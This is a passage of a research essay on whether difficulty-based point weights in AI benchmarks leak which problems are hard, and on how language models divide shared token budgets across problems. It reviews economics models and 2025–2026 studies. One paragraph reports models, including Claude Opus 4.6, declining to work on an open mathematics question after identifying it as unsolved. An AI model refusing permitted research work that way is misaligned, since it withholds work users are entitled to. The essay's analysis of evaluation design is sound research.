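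Al Nazi and Roy Dipta's results suggest that models don't make much use of it when they plan. They asked models to choose and order problems under a token limit equal to half of what the full set usually takes. On a scale where 0 matches a random order and 1 matches perfect knowledge of which problems the model solves and how many tokens each takes, the plans averaged 0.10 when only the overall limit applied. A hint could therefore help a lot, provided that it is about the model's own chances and token use.

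### Whose difficulty do the weights reveal?

A system can't learn more from the weights about which problems are hard for it than it could from the tester's measure of difficulty. So even if the weights reveal the tester's full ranking of problems by difficulty, they can still be nearly useless to the system for planning.

The medical questions in Li and colleagues' study come close to this. Besides asking for ratings, they had the 21 models answer the questions, and estimated from the results how hard each question was for models. The rank correlation with difficulty for students was just 0.13. Among the third of the questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were ones that more than 90% of the models answered correctly. Extra points for these questions would warn a model about problems that almost every model can solve. In SAT mathematics the correlation was 0.39 and the share of such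 questions was 32.2%, so there the warning would be somewhat better. (GPT-5 was among the strongest models in the study, and newer ones probably find even more of the hard questions easy.)

Li and colleagues also report that the models' ratings barely predicted their own mistakes. On average, a model had a 56% chance of having rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 reached 67%. Li and colleagues interpret this as a lack of introspection, which seems a bit strong, because the models were rating difficulty for students and had the answers in front of them. A model could correctly rate a question as hard for students and still find it easy to answer.

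Weights based on earlier models' results would probably be a better guide to which problems are hard for a new model than weights based on human results, and they might also be harder to guess from the problem text. When Lugoloobi and Russell trained probes on school mathematics questions, with difficulty estimated from language models' answers, the best correlation was 0.58, far below the 0.88 for competition problems with difficulty estimated from human results. They take this as a sign that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for other models. The school questions may also differ less in difficulty, which would lower the correlation. But if Lugoloobi and Russell are right, weights derived from earlier models' failures reveal more than weights derived from human results, because the information is more relevant to a new model and the model is less likely to have it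 already.

A system with unusual strengths can still go wrong using any of these weights, as Halmes's specialists would have. Halmes also considers agents that do best at one level of difficulty and worse on both easier and harder problems. Such an agent could use the tester's order only if it knew which level that was. If it assumed that the problems with the fewest points were its safest, it would start with the wrong ones.

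### Rewards as signals in economics

Economists have studied a similar inference in the case of pay. A worker who hears that a job pays unusually well may wonder what is wrong with it. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, turn this into a model with two players. The principal, who might be a manager, teacher or parent, knows how much effort a task costs. The agent has only a rough private impression, $\sigma$. The principal offers a bonus $b$ for success, and the agent decides whether to try. Trying leads to success with probability $\theta$, and success is worth $V$ to the agent even without the bonus. The agent therefore tries if

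$$\theta\,(V + b) \ge E[c \mid \sigma, b],$$

where the right-hand side is the cost $c$ that the agent expects after forming the impression and hearing the offer. The bonus appears on both sides. It makes success more valuable, but it can also make the task look worse.

A principal who knows that a task is unpleasant expects the agent to have a bad impression of it, and so has more reason to offer a large bonus. The agent understands this, so a large bonus makes the task look worse. Bénabou and Tirole prove that, in equilibrium, the bonus never falls as the task gets more unpleasant, and that a larger bonus makes the agent expect a more unpleasant task. The larger bonus still makes the agent more likely to try, because the incentive outweighs the discouraging impression. They warn that large bonuses go with unattractive tasks, so a simple comparison might lead an outside observer to think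 that bonuses discourage effort. The same mistake is possible with a benchmark, where systems may fail high-weight problems more often simply because those problems are harder.

The result holds only if the principal knows something that the agent doesn't and is more inclined to offer a high reward when the task is unattractive. If the principal's best offer doesn't depend on this private knowledge, the agent learns nothing from the offer. This is close to the independence condition for weights, where the agent's private impression corresponds to what a system can work out from the text.

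Experiments with people support the main prediction. In *Bad News*, Bremzen, Khokhlova and colleagues (2015) separated the direct effect of a reward on effort from the effect of what the reward reveals about the task. Their participants correctly inferred from high rewards that a task was difficult. As the theory predicts, this inference reduced effort, while the direct incentive increased it.

Cryder, London and colleagues (2010), in *Informative inducement*, found a similar pattern in three experiments on payment for taking part in risky research. Higher payments made people more willing to take part, but also made the studies seem riskier and led people to spend more time viewing the risk information. People assumed that higher payment meant higher risk even though research guidelines usually forbid payment for risk, so a high payment should not indicate a dangerous study. The effect grew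 stronger in the third experiment, when Cryder and colleagues explicitly stated a link between payment and risk.

This suggests a problem for benchmarks that the independence condition doesn't cover. Even if a designer sets weights by practical value alone, so that they reveal nothing about difficulty, a system may still assume that problems worth more points are harder and plan around that false assumption. The experiments tested people, but a language model could plausibly learn to do the same from the many exams in its training data that give more points for hard questions.

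The comparison with Bénabou and Tirole's model fails in one important respect, because a tester may not be choosing weights to persuade anybody. In their model, the principal wants the task done, and the agent learns from the bonus by asking why the principal thought it necessary. A tester may only want a good measurement, and may have set the weights by formula before knowing which systems would take the test. What a system can infer then depends on how the formula relates to difficulty. People also draw inferences from rewards when nobody is trying to persuade them. *The delay-reward heuristic* (Skylark, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes research showing that people infer probabilities from payoffs because risk and reward go together in many environments. It also reports that people who saw a larger delayed reward assumed a longer delay.

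A tester without a motive may reveal more about difficulty than one with a motive. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the principal can't offer a different bonus for every level of cost. If each bonus revealed the cost exactly, the agent would ignore their own private impression of it, and the principal would always prefer the smallest bonus that gets the task done. Some tasks of different cost must therefore carry the same bonus, so the bonus reveals only a range of costs, as a tier does. A tester who applies a strictly increasing formula has no such reason to group problems together, and publishes their full order of difficulty.

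## What can a tested system gain from knowing which problems are hard?

The gain depends mainly on whether the system has to divide a fixed amount of effort among the problems. If it has 10,000 tokens for the whole test, every token it uses on a problem it can't solve leaves one fewer for the others. If it has 10,000 tokens for each problem, a hopeless attempt takes nothing away from the others, so knowing that a problem is hard helps much less.

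### A shared budget as a knapsack problem

The shared case is a version of the knapsack problem, a standard optimization problem about filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable selection of items. Let $c_j$ be the effort that problem $j$ takes, $p_j$ the system's chance of solving it with that effort, $w_j$ its weight and $B$ the budget. The system sets $z_j = 1$ for each problem it attempts and $z_j = 0$ for each one it skips, and its best plan solves

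$$\max_{z} \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\, p_j\, z_j \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\, z_j \le B.$$

Only the benchmark's designer can supply the weights. The system has to estimate the resources each problem will take and its own chance of solving it, because both depend on the system. Weights based on difficulty can help it make these estimates.

Suppose six problems require 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 8 units of work, and a system can do 10 units in total. It solves any problem on which it does all the required work. With equal weights, it scores highest by solving the three easy problems and the two medium ones, which takes 9 units. A system that can't tell the problems apart might take them in random order and work until it has used all 10 units. It solves at least $k$ problems if the first $k$ in its order require no more than 10 units together. For $k$ from 1 to 5, the probabilities are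 1, 13/15, 13/20, 1/3 and 1/6. Their sum, about 3.0, is the average number of problems it solves. Knowing how much work each problem requires lets the system solve about two more of the six problems on average.

Now suppose an easy problem counts 1 point, a medium one 2 and the hard one 6, for a total of 13. The five easy and medium problems are worth 7 points together, but the hard problem and two easy ones are worth 8 and just fit into the budget. The table compares four ways of taking the test.

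| What the system knows and does | Equal weights: problems solved, of 6 | 1, 2 and 6 points: points earned, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; random order | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Order of difficulty; easiest first | 5 | 7 |
| Order of difficulty; hardest first | 1 | 6 |
| All costs and weights; best plan | 5 | 8 |

Published difficulty weights leak which problems are hard, and they also give a system an incentive to plan differently. The example lets us separate these effects. If the designer prints the values 1, 2 and 6 but announces that all problems count equally, the values serve only as difficulty labels. A system that starts with the lowest ones then solves five problems instead of 3.0, and this gain comes from the leak alone. When a system already knows how hard each problem is, it learns nothing about difficulty from the printed values. The weights still make a different plan best, and the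 system earns 8 points instead of 7 because of the incentive alone. In a real test with difficulty weights, both effects occur together.

Points are a poor guide if the system ignores effort. A system that attempts the problems worth the most points first earns 6, hardly better than the random order and worse than starting with the easiest. Ranking problems by points per unit of effort doesn't find the best plan either. The ratios are 1 for the easy problems, 0.75 for the hard one and 0.67 for the medium ones, but after the three easy problems the hard one no longer fits, so the system earns 7 points. It has to compare whole plans to find the one that earns 8.

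The system with no information gets 60% of the best possible result under equal weights and 70% under the difficulty weights. In this example, skill at judging difficulty makes more difference when the weights are equal, which fits Halmes's hope that withholding difficulty would separate good groups from bad ones. The figures would change with the number of units each problem takes and the number the system has. With 17 units, the system would have enough for all six problems, and the information would not improve its score.

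The example also assumes that every problem can be solved with enough effort, which may not be true of real problems. *To Think or Not to Think*, a 2026 study of reasoning length, found that the number of tokens a model uses makes little difference on easy questions, which it gets right anyway, or on the hardest ones, which it gets wrong anyway. Length matters mainly on questions that the model solves some of the time, so a system with a limited token budget would benefit from knowing which problems those are. A high weight may mean that a problem is hard but solvable, which could justify using many tokens, or that the system can't solve it, which would justify using none.

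### When each problem has its own budget

If each of the six problems has its own allowance of 3 units, the system solves the three easy and two medium problems every time, in any order, and no information about difficulty or weights can change that. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* that reasoning models are usually evaluated one question at a time. For most benchmarks, then, leaked information about difficulty should have little effect on the score.

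This assumes that a system uses its allowance when it needs to, and agents often stop long before that. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave language-model agents three hours for each of 40 recently solved research questions in mathematics. The agents worked on one question per session and, in the main condition, had no access to the literature. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two GPT-6 models ended most attempts within minutes. When Yao and colleagues resumed the same sessions and told the agents how much time remained, GPT-6.1-sol went from two solved questions to seven, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from none to four. The open-weight models, which tended to run longer from the start, changed by two questions at most. The agents gave up this early even though Yao and colleagues had removed lines that revealed whether a question was still open, which might have discouraged them.

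A difficulty label might well discourage models further. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, describes working with several models on an open question about AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm. Claude Opus 4.6 often declined to work on the question after identifying it as unsolved, and Wang had the same difficulty with all the models. GPT-5.4 Pro eventually produced the central construction of a counterexample, so the refusals did not reliably show what the models could do. OpenAI seems to have anticipated this reaction. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the company's successful prompt told the model not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before considering giving up. Both cases suggest that the cue "this is unsolved" can reduce effort, but neither compares prompts that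 differ only in that cue, and OpenAI's prompt also had up to 64 agents working in parallel.

When a problem has its own budget, a high point value could raise or lower the effort a system puts into it. The points make success more valuable, but they may also make the problem look hopeless, much as a large bonus makes a task look unpleasant in Bénabou and Tirole's model.

Knowing that a problem is hard can also help a system interpret its own failures. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), a theoretical paper on how to divide effort between approaches, points out that a lack of success can mean either that the approach is wrong or that the problem takes a long time to solve. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and a valid approach succeeds in any given hour with probability 0.5 if the problem is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. After three hours without success, the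 chance that the approach is valid falls to 11% on an easy problem but only to 42% on a hard one. A solver who knows that the problem is hard therefore has more reason to keep going, and one who wrongly thinks it is easy would probably abandon a good idea.

A penalty for wrong answers also makes difficulty matter, even when every problem has a separate budget. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, the system should answer only when its chance of success is above one half, so it has to identify the problems that meet that threshold.

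### How well do models know their own chances?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this kind of decision in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. They first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though the Claude models showed an improving trend.

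In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered the models nine work contracts in a row, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. The tasks were chosen so that the model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half of the contracts. Its profits rose because it became more selective, not because it got better at telling which tasks it could solve.

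All the models made approximately rational decisions given their own estimates, but the estimates were wrong. This suggests that such models would make good use of leaked information about difficulty. If "easy" and "hard" labels were right 80% of the time about whether a model can do a task, a model that accepted only the contracts marked "easy" would earn 30 cents per offer, well over half of what it would earn with perfect foresight.

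Working on a task doesn't reliably make the estimates more accurate. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models fix real software and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that didn't. Barkan and colleagues had switched reasoning off in the first two experiments because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be better calibrated.

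*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) gives a similar result for comparisons between problems. Each model ranked four multiple-choice questions at a time by how hard it would find them. The correct ranking put questions the model answered wrongly above those it answered correctly, with ties broken by the number of tokens it used. Reasoning models answered 88.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.1% for the others, but were no better at the ranking.

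Models' internal states may contain better estimates of difficulty than the models' stated estimates. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) trained probes on the internal states of four models, recorded while each read a problem, to predict how many tokens a Qwen model would need for it. The rank correlation between predicted and actual token counts was 0.77 to 0.79. A system needs estimates of its own token use for the knapsack problem, but the probes for all four models predicted the same Qwen model's token use, rather than each model's own.

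For agents that use tools over many steps, difficulty estimates based on the task description are much weaker. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted an item response model to the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks to estimate each task's difficulty. They then tried to predict that difficulty from the task description and a short piece of reasoning about the task by Claude Sonnet 4.6. One useful signal was how uncertain smaller models were about each next word of that reasoning. The best predictor's rank correlation with difficulty was 0.40 when it had seen other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 on a benchmark that was new to it. If predictions and difficulties follow a joint normal distribution, the predictor would correctly pick the harder of two tasks about 64% and 58% of the time, respectively. The length of the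 description alone gave correlations of around 0.1.

Krsteski and Meyer predicted difficulty for a population of agents, and an individual agent may have more information about its own strengths. Still, these results suggest that difficulty weights would add more information on agentic tasks than on mathematics questions, where a model's first reading of a question already contains a good deal of information about its difficulty.

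### Training a model to predict its costs

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to plan under a shared token budget. Each test had three mathematics problems: an easy one from GSM8K, a medium one from MATH and a hard one from AIME, an American competition. The model saw all three at once but had to answer them in the given order, using at most 1,024 or 512 tokens for the whole test. Each correct answer earned one point. This can be described as a knapsack problem in which the model picks one of several levels of effort for each question and can't go back.

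The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to write a tag before each solution, which either predicted the solution's length (fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512 tokens, or more than 512 tokens) or marked the problem "skip". Zhao and colleagues set the tags in the training examples from the number of tokens in the model's own correct solutions, and used "skip" for problems that the model failed in every attempt. The second stage was reinforcement learning on whole papers. The model earned a reward for a problem only if its answer was correct and the solution's length matched the tag.

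The table gives average scores out of 3. The hardest problem can come anywhere but first in the mixed order, and always comes first in the other.

| Version of the model | Mixed order, 1,024 tokens | Mixed order, 512 tokens | Hardest first, 1,024 tokens | Hardest first, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Fully trained | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Trained without cost tags | 1.21 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.68 |
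| Untrained, tags from another model | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

With a tight budget of 512 tokens and the hardest problem first, the trained model scored 0.93, while the much larger GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.32 and 0.49. The cost tags account for only part of this gain. The model in the third row, which went through both stages of training with rewards for correct answers alone, did slightly better than the full method at 1,024 tokens, the budget used in training, and clearly worse at 512. Predicting costs explicitly seems to help only when a model has to adapt to a tighter budget than it trained with.

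Some of the improvement has nothing to do with dividing up a token budget. The untrained model solved no more with 4,096 tokens for three problems than with 2,048, so a lack of tokens was no longer limiting it. The trained model still scored 38% with 4,096 tokens, compared with 21% to 23% for the untrained one. Its predicted levels of token use matched the actual levels 87% to 92% of the time. This doesn't prove that it can foresee how much work a problem needs, because the reward also gives it a reason to fit the length of its solution to its prediction.

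### Labels and point values in the prompt

The last row of the table comes close to a pure leak, where the solver is told which problems are hard but the scoring stays the same. A separate model, Jev, read the three problems and a description of the solver, then gave each problem one of the four tags. The untrained solver received the tags before it started, and every problem still counted one point. The tags didn't help it, and three of the four scores fell slightly.

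On multiple-choice questions, the same procedure raised the score from 0.06 to 0.97 with 256 tokens and the hardest question first. Most of that gain probably came from the change in procedure and not from outside information, because the score still reached 0.93 when the solver produced the tags itself. In the other three conditions, the scores with Jev's tags and with the solver's own tags were within 0.04 of each other. The experiment is a weak test of how much a leak would help, because Jev's tags were predictions that may have been wrong, and a model of this size may be unable to use accurate ones.

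Fan and colleagues varied how many points each question was worth. Like Al Nazi and Roy Dipta's TRIAGE and *R^3-Bench* (2026), their test puts several problems under one token budget. They gave exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions to five models they ran themselves, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and to two versions of DeepSeek-V4. The prompt included the budget, the points beside each question and an instruction to maximize the total score. The same questions appeared under four schemes: equal points, random points, more points for harder questions, and more points for easier ones. The unequal values generally ranged from 1 to 15. Fan and colleagues didn't show the models the difficulty ratings used in the last two schemes or tell them how the points were set.

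The models' effort depended little on the points. When points were assigned at random, the rank correlation between a question's points and a model's effort, measured in tokens, was 0.00 for exams of 5 questions, 0.04 for 10 and 0.11 for 20. Effort depended far more on position, because the models largely worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on later ones. In the longest exams, the correlation between position and effort was −0.48. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on fewer than 5 of 20 questions. When Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment with programming questions, the correlation between points and effort was again close to zero.

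The order of work does show signs of a weak reaction, though. When the questions ran from hard to easy, all five smaller models followed the printed order less closely if the easy questions carried the most points than if the hard ones did. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between printed order and working order was 0.55 with the most valuable questions first and −0.25 with them last. The two DeepSeek-V4 models reacted much less. When the easy questions were the most valuable but came last, these models still started on the hard ones and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy questions came first.

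These models had a lot to gain from better choices. Fan and colleagues also tested each question alone, with up to 40,960 tokens, to see which ones a model could answer. In ten-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the models spent 32% of their tokens on questions that they failed even with this allowance. Their choices were also no better than chance when compared with the best choices by points per token. They did not choose better when points rose with difficulty, even though the points then showed which questions were easy.

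Advice to plan had a limited effect. One version of the prompt warned that the questions differed in difficulty and asked the model to spend its budget wisely. In exams of 20 questions, the five smaller models then did substantial work on 54% of the questions instead of 40%, but the link between points and effort became even weaker. All seven models would have done better in the longest exams with no choice at all. When each question came in its own prompt with a twentieth of the budget, the average score was five percentage points higher than in the shared exam. (Separate prompts also prevent the questions from interfering with each other, so poor planning may not explain the whole difference.)

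Difficulty weights revealed information about which problems were hard, but the models in this study hardly used it. This doesn't contradict Barkan and colleagues' finding that models made roughly rational decisions, because accepting or declining one contract is much simpler than dividing a budget among 20 questions. The result may not hold for stronger models, or for models trained on shared budgets, as Zhao and colleagues' were.

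Fan and colleagues' design also can't show how much of any reaction to difficulty weights is due to the weights leaking which questions are hard. Random points provide an incentive without this leak, while points that follow difficulty provide both. The design lacks a condition with the leak but no incentive, in which accurate difficulty labels appear beside questions that all count the same. Raw scores under the four schemes aren't comparable either, because a model whose answers don't depend on the points will score higher when easy questions are worth more. An experiment that added the labels and scored every answer sheet with the same weights could separate the two effects.

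## What do benchmarks with a shared budget tell the models they test?

Three benchmarks from 2026 give a model several problems and a single budget, but differ in what they disclose about difficulty. In TRIAGE, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta print the same value beside every problem so that the values can't show which ones are hard. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also counts all problems equally, but prints no values. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes USACOArena, a programming contest in which agents are told that harder problems earn more points.

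### What the prompts disclose

TRIAGE tests planning separately from solving. A model first answers every problem once, each in its own session, and Al Nazi and Roy Dipta record whether the answer is right and how many tokens it took. The model then receives a pool of problems, usually 30, and writes a plan that lists the problems it would attempt, in order, with a number of tokens for each. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta use the recorded results to calculate how many points the plan would have earned, without having the model carry it out. The 1,299 problems cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and expert questions from many fields.

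The planning prompt contains the text of each problem, an identifier, the note "points: 1" and the budget, but not the recorded results or token counts. The equal values follow from the same argument that Halmes made for groups of agents in 2013. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta don't cite Halmes and seem to have arrived at it independently.

Wang and colleagues built contests of six problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of tokens three reference models used on it without a limit. In each field, the 150 problems with the shortest outputs count as easy, the next 100 as medium and the last 50 as hard. Every contest has three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order. The budget is in tokens in one setting, where the models only write text, and in actions, such as running a program, in the other, where they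 work in a command-line environment.

The contest prompt includes an instruction to maximize the total score but omits each problem's value and tier. Wang and colleagues use the tiers only to build contests and analyse results, and they explain the fixed mixture as a way to keep contests comparable. They don't describe hiding the tiers as a defence against leakage, but it still matters, because showing points that rose with the tier would reveal the tier of every problem.

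Another version of this prompt labels each problem's difficulty but still counts all problems equally, so it reveals which problems are hard without offering more credit for solving them. Fan and colleagues' experiment lacks this condition, and Wang and colleagues report no results for it.

USACOArena takes its problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), a programming competition with four divisions. A contest has three problems from each division, worth 1 point each in Bronze, 2 in Silver, 5 in Gold and 10 in Platinum, for a maximum of 54. Zhou and colleagues compare agents with human competitors using boundaries at 3, 9 and 24 points, the totals for solving every problem up through Bronze, Silver and Gold. Each agent has 20 million credits to spend on tokens, hints and test runs. It can submit a solution at any time and immediately learns whether the solution is correct.

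The prompt gives the four point values and states that harder problems are worth more, but the list of available problems shows only their identifiers. An agent has to open a problem to see its details, and Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether these include the division. If they do, the agent learns which of 369,600 possible assignments of problems to divisions is correct, which amounts to 18.5 bits of information. If they don't, the agent has to work out each problem's weight from its content.

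Zhou and colleagues modelled their contest on the ICPC, a university programming competition, because they consider it closer to real software engineering than other formats. That doesn't explain the weights, since every solved problem counts the same in the ICPC. They also kept strategic advice out of the prompt so that any strategy would be the agent's own. Difficulty labels would undermine this aim, because they help an agent decide where to start. The prompt also includes an instruction to solve as many problems as possible, which can conflict with earning the most points, because one Platinum problem is worth as much as ten Bronze ones.

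| | TRIAGE | R³-Bench | USACOArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems per test | Usually 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Value of a problem | 1 point, printed | 1 point, not printed | 1, 2, 5 or 10 points by division; the rule is printed |
| Difficulty labels | None | None in the reported runs | Unclear |
| Order | Shuffled | Shuffled | Not stated |
| Shared budget | Tokens, 25% to 100% of the model's usual use | Tokens or actions, 20% or 80% of the model's usual use | 20 million credits for each agent |
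| Feedback during the test | None | Results of the model's own tool use, in one setting | Verdict on every submission |

### Planning from the problem text

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta measure the quality of a plan by its efficiency,

$$\eta = \frac{V - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}}.$$

$V$ is the number of points the plan earns. $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average for 1,000 random orders of the same problems, and $V_{\text{best}}$ is the most a planner could earn if it knew all the recorded results and token counts (the solution of the knapsack problem). An efficiency of 0 matches the random average, 1 matches the best possible score, and a negative value is worse than the random average.

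These benchmarks score each plan in two ways. If the allocations are advisory, each problem uses as many tokens as it took in the recorded session, regardless of its allotment, and scoring goes down the list until the next problem no longer fits into the budget. If the allocations are binding, a problem earns its point only if the plan allotted at least as many tokens as the recorded answer took. The full allotment comes out of the budget whether or not the problem earns its point.

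The main experiment covered 20 models in 30 configurations, because ten ran both with and without extended reasoning. With a budget of half the usual tokens, the mean efficiency was 0.10 with advisory allocations and −0.60 with binding ones. On a scale where perfect knowledge would earn 10 points and a random order about 4.5, the average plan earned about 5 with advisory allocations and 1.2 with binding ones.

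A plan with a good order can still fall far below zero by allotting too few tokens, because the random orders in the comparison don't have to fix any allocations. The negative figure therefore doesn't mean that the models were worse than chance at telling easy problems from hard ones. The models constantly allotted too few tokens. In one round of plans, 80% of the chosen problems got less than they needed, typically by a factor of four. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it calls the number an estimate and doesn't warn that a low one can forfeit the point. It also limits the sum of the estimates to the budget. The models chose about two thirds of the problems with half the usual tokens, so some of their estimates had to be low, but this accounts for much less than a factor of four.

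Al Nazi and Roy Dipta then changed only the allocations, keeping the chosen problems, their order and the total budget the same. Giving each problem its recorded token count plus 20% raised the binding efficiency from −0.57 to 0.12, still far below a perfect 1. The same plans scored 0.21 with advisory allocations, so this change recovered 89% of the gap between the two ways of scoring. Dividing the budget equally among the chosen problems recovered 57%.

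The equal division uses no information about difficulty, so more than half of the loss from binding allocations came from a mistake that a model could avoid without knowing which problems are hard. Difficulty weights would probably do little to reduce the rest, because they show which problems need more tokens but not how many more.

The advisory score is a better indication of how well a model judges problems from their text. Its average was 0.10, but models differed widely. In a single round of plans, GLM 5.1 scored between 0.68 and 0.88 in all four subject areas, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B scored between −0.94 and −0.28, both in their standard modes. So at least one model could plan quite well without help from the weights. This fits Halmes's claim that hiding difficulty separates good planners from bad ones. It doesn't show that revealing difficulty would narrow the differences, because the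 models in the study never saw it.

In another test, models in ten configurations made plans for pools containing only problems they had already solved. Given two problems, they put the one that needed less of the budget first 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order, so they had some sense of which problems needed less, but not much. They were also fairly poor at spotting unsolvable problems. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta mixed in questions that had no answer, ten models left out an average of 26% of them without extended reasoning and 47% with it.

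In R³-Bench, the models have to solve the problems as well as plan. Wang and colleagues compared each model's contest score with the score from the best allocation of the same budget. To find that allocation, they ran every problem alone five times at each of five budget levels, then searched all 46,656 ways of giving each of a contest's six problems one of those levels or nothing. Across six models, three fields, two settings and two budget sizes, the best allocation beat the contest score in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Without tools, it led to an average of 1.16 more solved problems out of six.

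Part of this lead is luck, since the search picks the highest of several noisy success rates. If a model solved a problem half the time at each of five budget levels, and each level had five runs, the highest observed rate would average about 75%. The real loss is therefore probably smaller than 1.16 problems, though some gaps are large. With the tighter budget and no tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 2.34 mathematics problems per contest, compared with 3.94 for the best allocation.

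Wang and colleagues also compared the contest score with equal allocation, which counts a problem if the model solved it on its own within a sixth of the contest's budget in at least one of 25 attempts. With the looser budget and no tools, equal allocation gave a higher score for three of the six models according to the abstract, but four according to the results section (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8). Requiring only one success is generous, so these models might not do better with six separate budgets. Equal shares of the tighter budget can also be very small. GPT-5.5 had six tokens for each abstract reasoning problem, and its score under equal allocation was close to zero.

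Seeing six problems at once doesn't seem to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but told them to solve only one, with a generous budget. Accuracy was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than when the models saw the problem alone.

Agents with tools can also learn about difficulty as they work, much as Halmes's groups did. Wang and colleagues required three models to take one action on every problem before taking a second on any. In programming, the rule helped all three models and raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average from 2.60 solved problems per contest to 4.10. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, it helped some models and hurt others. Wang and colleagues suggest that a first attempt is more informative in programming because the agent can compile its code and run tests.

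### Planning when harder problems earn more

Zhou and colleagues ran eight models in the four contests of the 2024–2025 season. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average of 14.0 points, and GPT-5-Codex came second with 9.4. GPT-5-Codex had the higher best score, 29 points to 19, but it usually lost because it attempted few problems. It got most of those right on the first submission and used less than a quarter of its credits on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted many more problems, had more failures and used about two thirds of its credits. Both models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably score much higher.

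Zhou and colleagues conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the better competitor but not necessarily the better problem solver. That seems right for this contest, but the advantage of a broad strategy depends on the rules. A wrong submission carries a penalty of only 100 in a contest with 20 million credits, and penalties only matter for breaking ties, so an agent that is unsure of its solution has almost nothing to lose by submitting it. If the contest deducted a point for each wrong answer, the cautious agent might have won more often.

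They also found that agents misjudged their own abilities. Lower-ranked agents spent credits on problems far too hard for them and missed points on easier ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to safer, lower-value problems even though it could solve some from the Platinum division.

Another part of the study provides an estimate of how much this lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Zhou and colleagues gave the model every problem separately and recorded the credits it used. It solved ten problems from the December 2024 contest, including one from Platinum, using 14.1 million credits in total. In a contest, these ten would earn 34 points and fit easily within the budget, but the model's best score in any contest was 19. It had only one run at each problem, so luck may have helped, and 34 points is an optimistic target.

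The Platinum problem also took Gemini 2.5 Pro surprisingly few credits: 0.57 million, compared with 1.6 to 2.7 million for each Silver problem and 1.1 to 4.0 million for each Gold one. Telling this agent that the problem was worth ten points would have accurately conveyed its value but misled the agent about its difficulty. An agent that avoided the problem because of its division would have missed the most points per credit among the harder problems.

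Zhou and colleagues tried other point values in the February 2025 contest, with three runs for each version. When every problem earned one point, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved an average of 5.0 problems per run. When Bronze, Silver, Gold and Platinum problems earned 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points, it averaged 19.7 points. It can't have solved any Gold or Platinum problems in those runs, because even one Gold problem would have raised the average by 33 points. The only combination that gives 19.7 is nine Bronze and five Silver problems over the three runs, or 4.7 problems per run.

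Under the normal values, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.2 points in the same contest. Bronze and Silver together are worth only 9, so it must have solved some Gold or Platinum problems. Much larger rewards for hard problems therefore did not lead it to solve more of them. Three runs are too few to conclude that the larger rewards made it do worse. It may have used its credits on Platinum problems that it couldn't solve, or the values may not have affected its choices, as with the models in Fan and colleagues' exams.

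### What can a score mean?

High efficiency in TRIAGE means that a model used the text of the problems and its estimate of its own abilities to work out which ones to attempt and in what order. A high score in R³-Bench requires similar judgments, but the model also has to do the work and can change its plan along the way. If USACOArena shows agents the divisions, its score would measure planning when the difficulty is given, and an agent that can't judge difficulty could still do well by using the labels, for example by solving all the Bronze problems first.

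For some purposes, that is the right thing to measure. Software teams often label tasks by priority and expected effort, and an agent working for them should be able to use those labels. Poor planning is also easier to identify when the agent has been told which problems are hard. If it spends most of its credits on a Platinum problem and gets nowhere, it can't have mistaken the problem for an easy one. In TRIAGE or R³-Bench, the same failure could come from misjudging the problem's difficulty or from planning badly.

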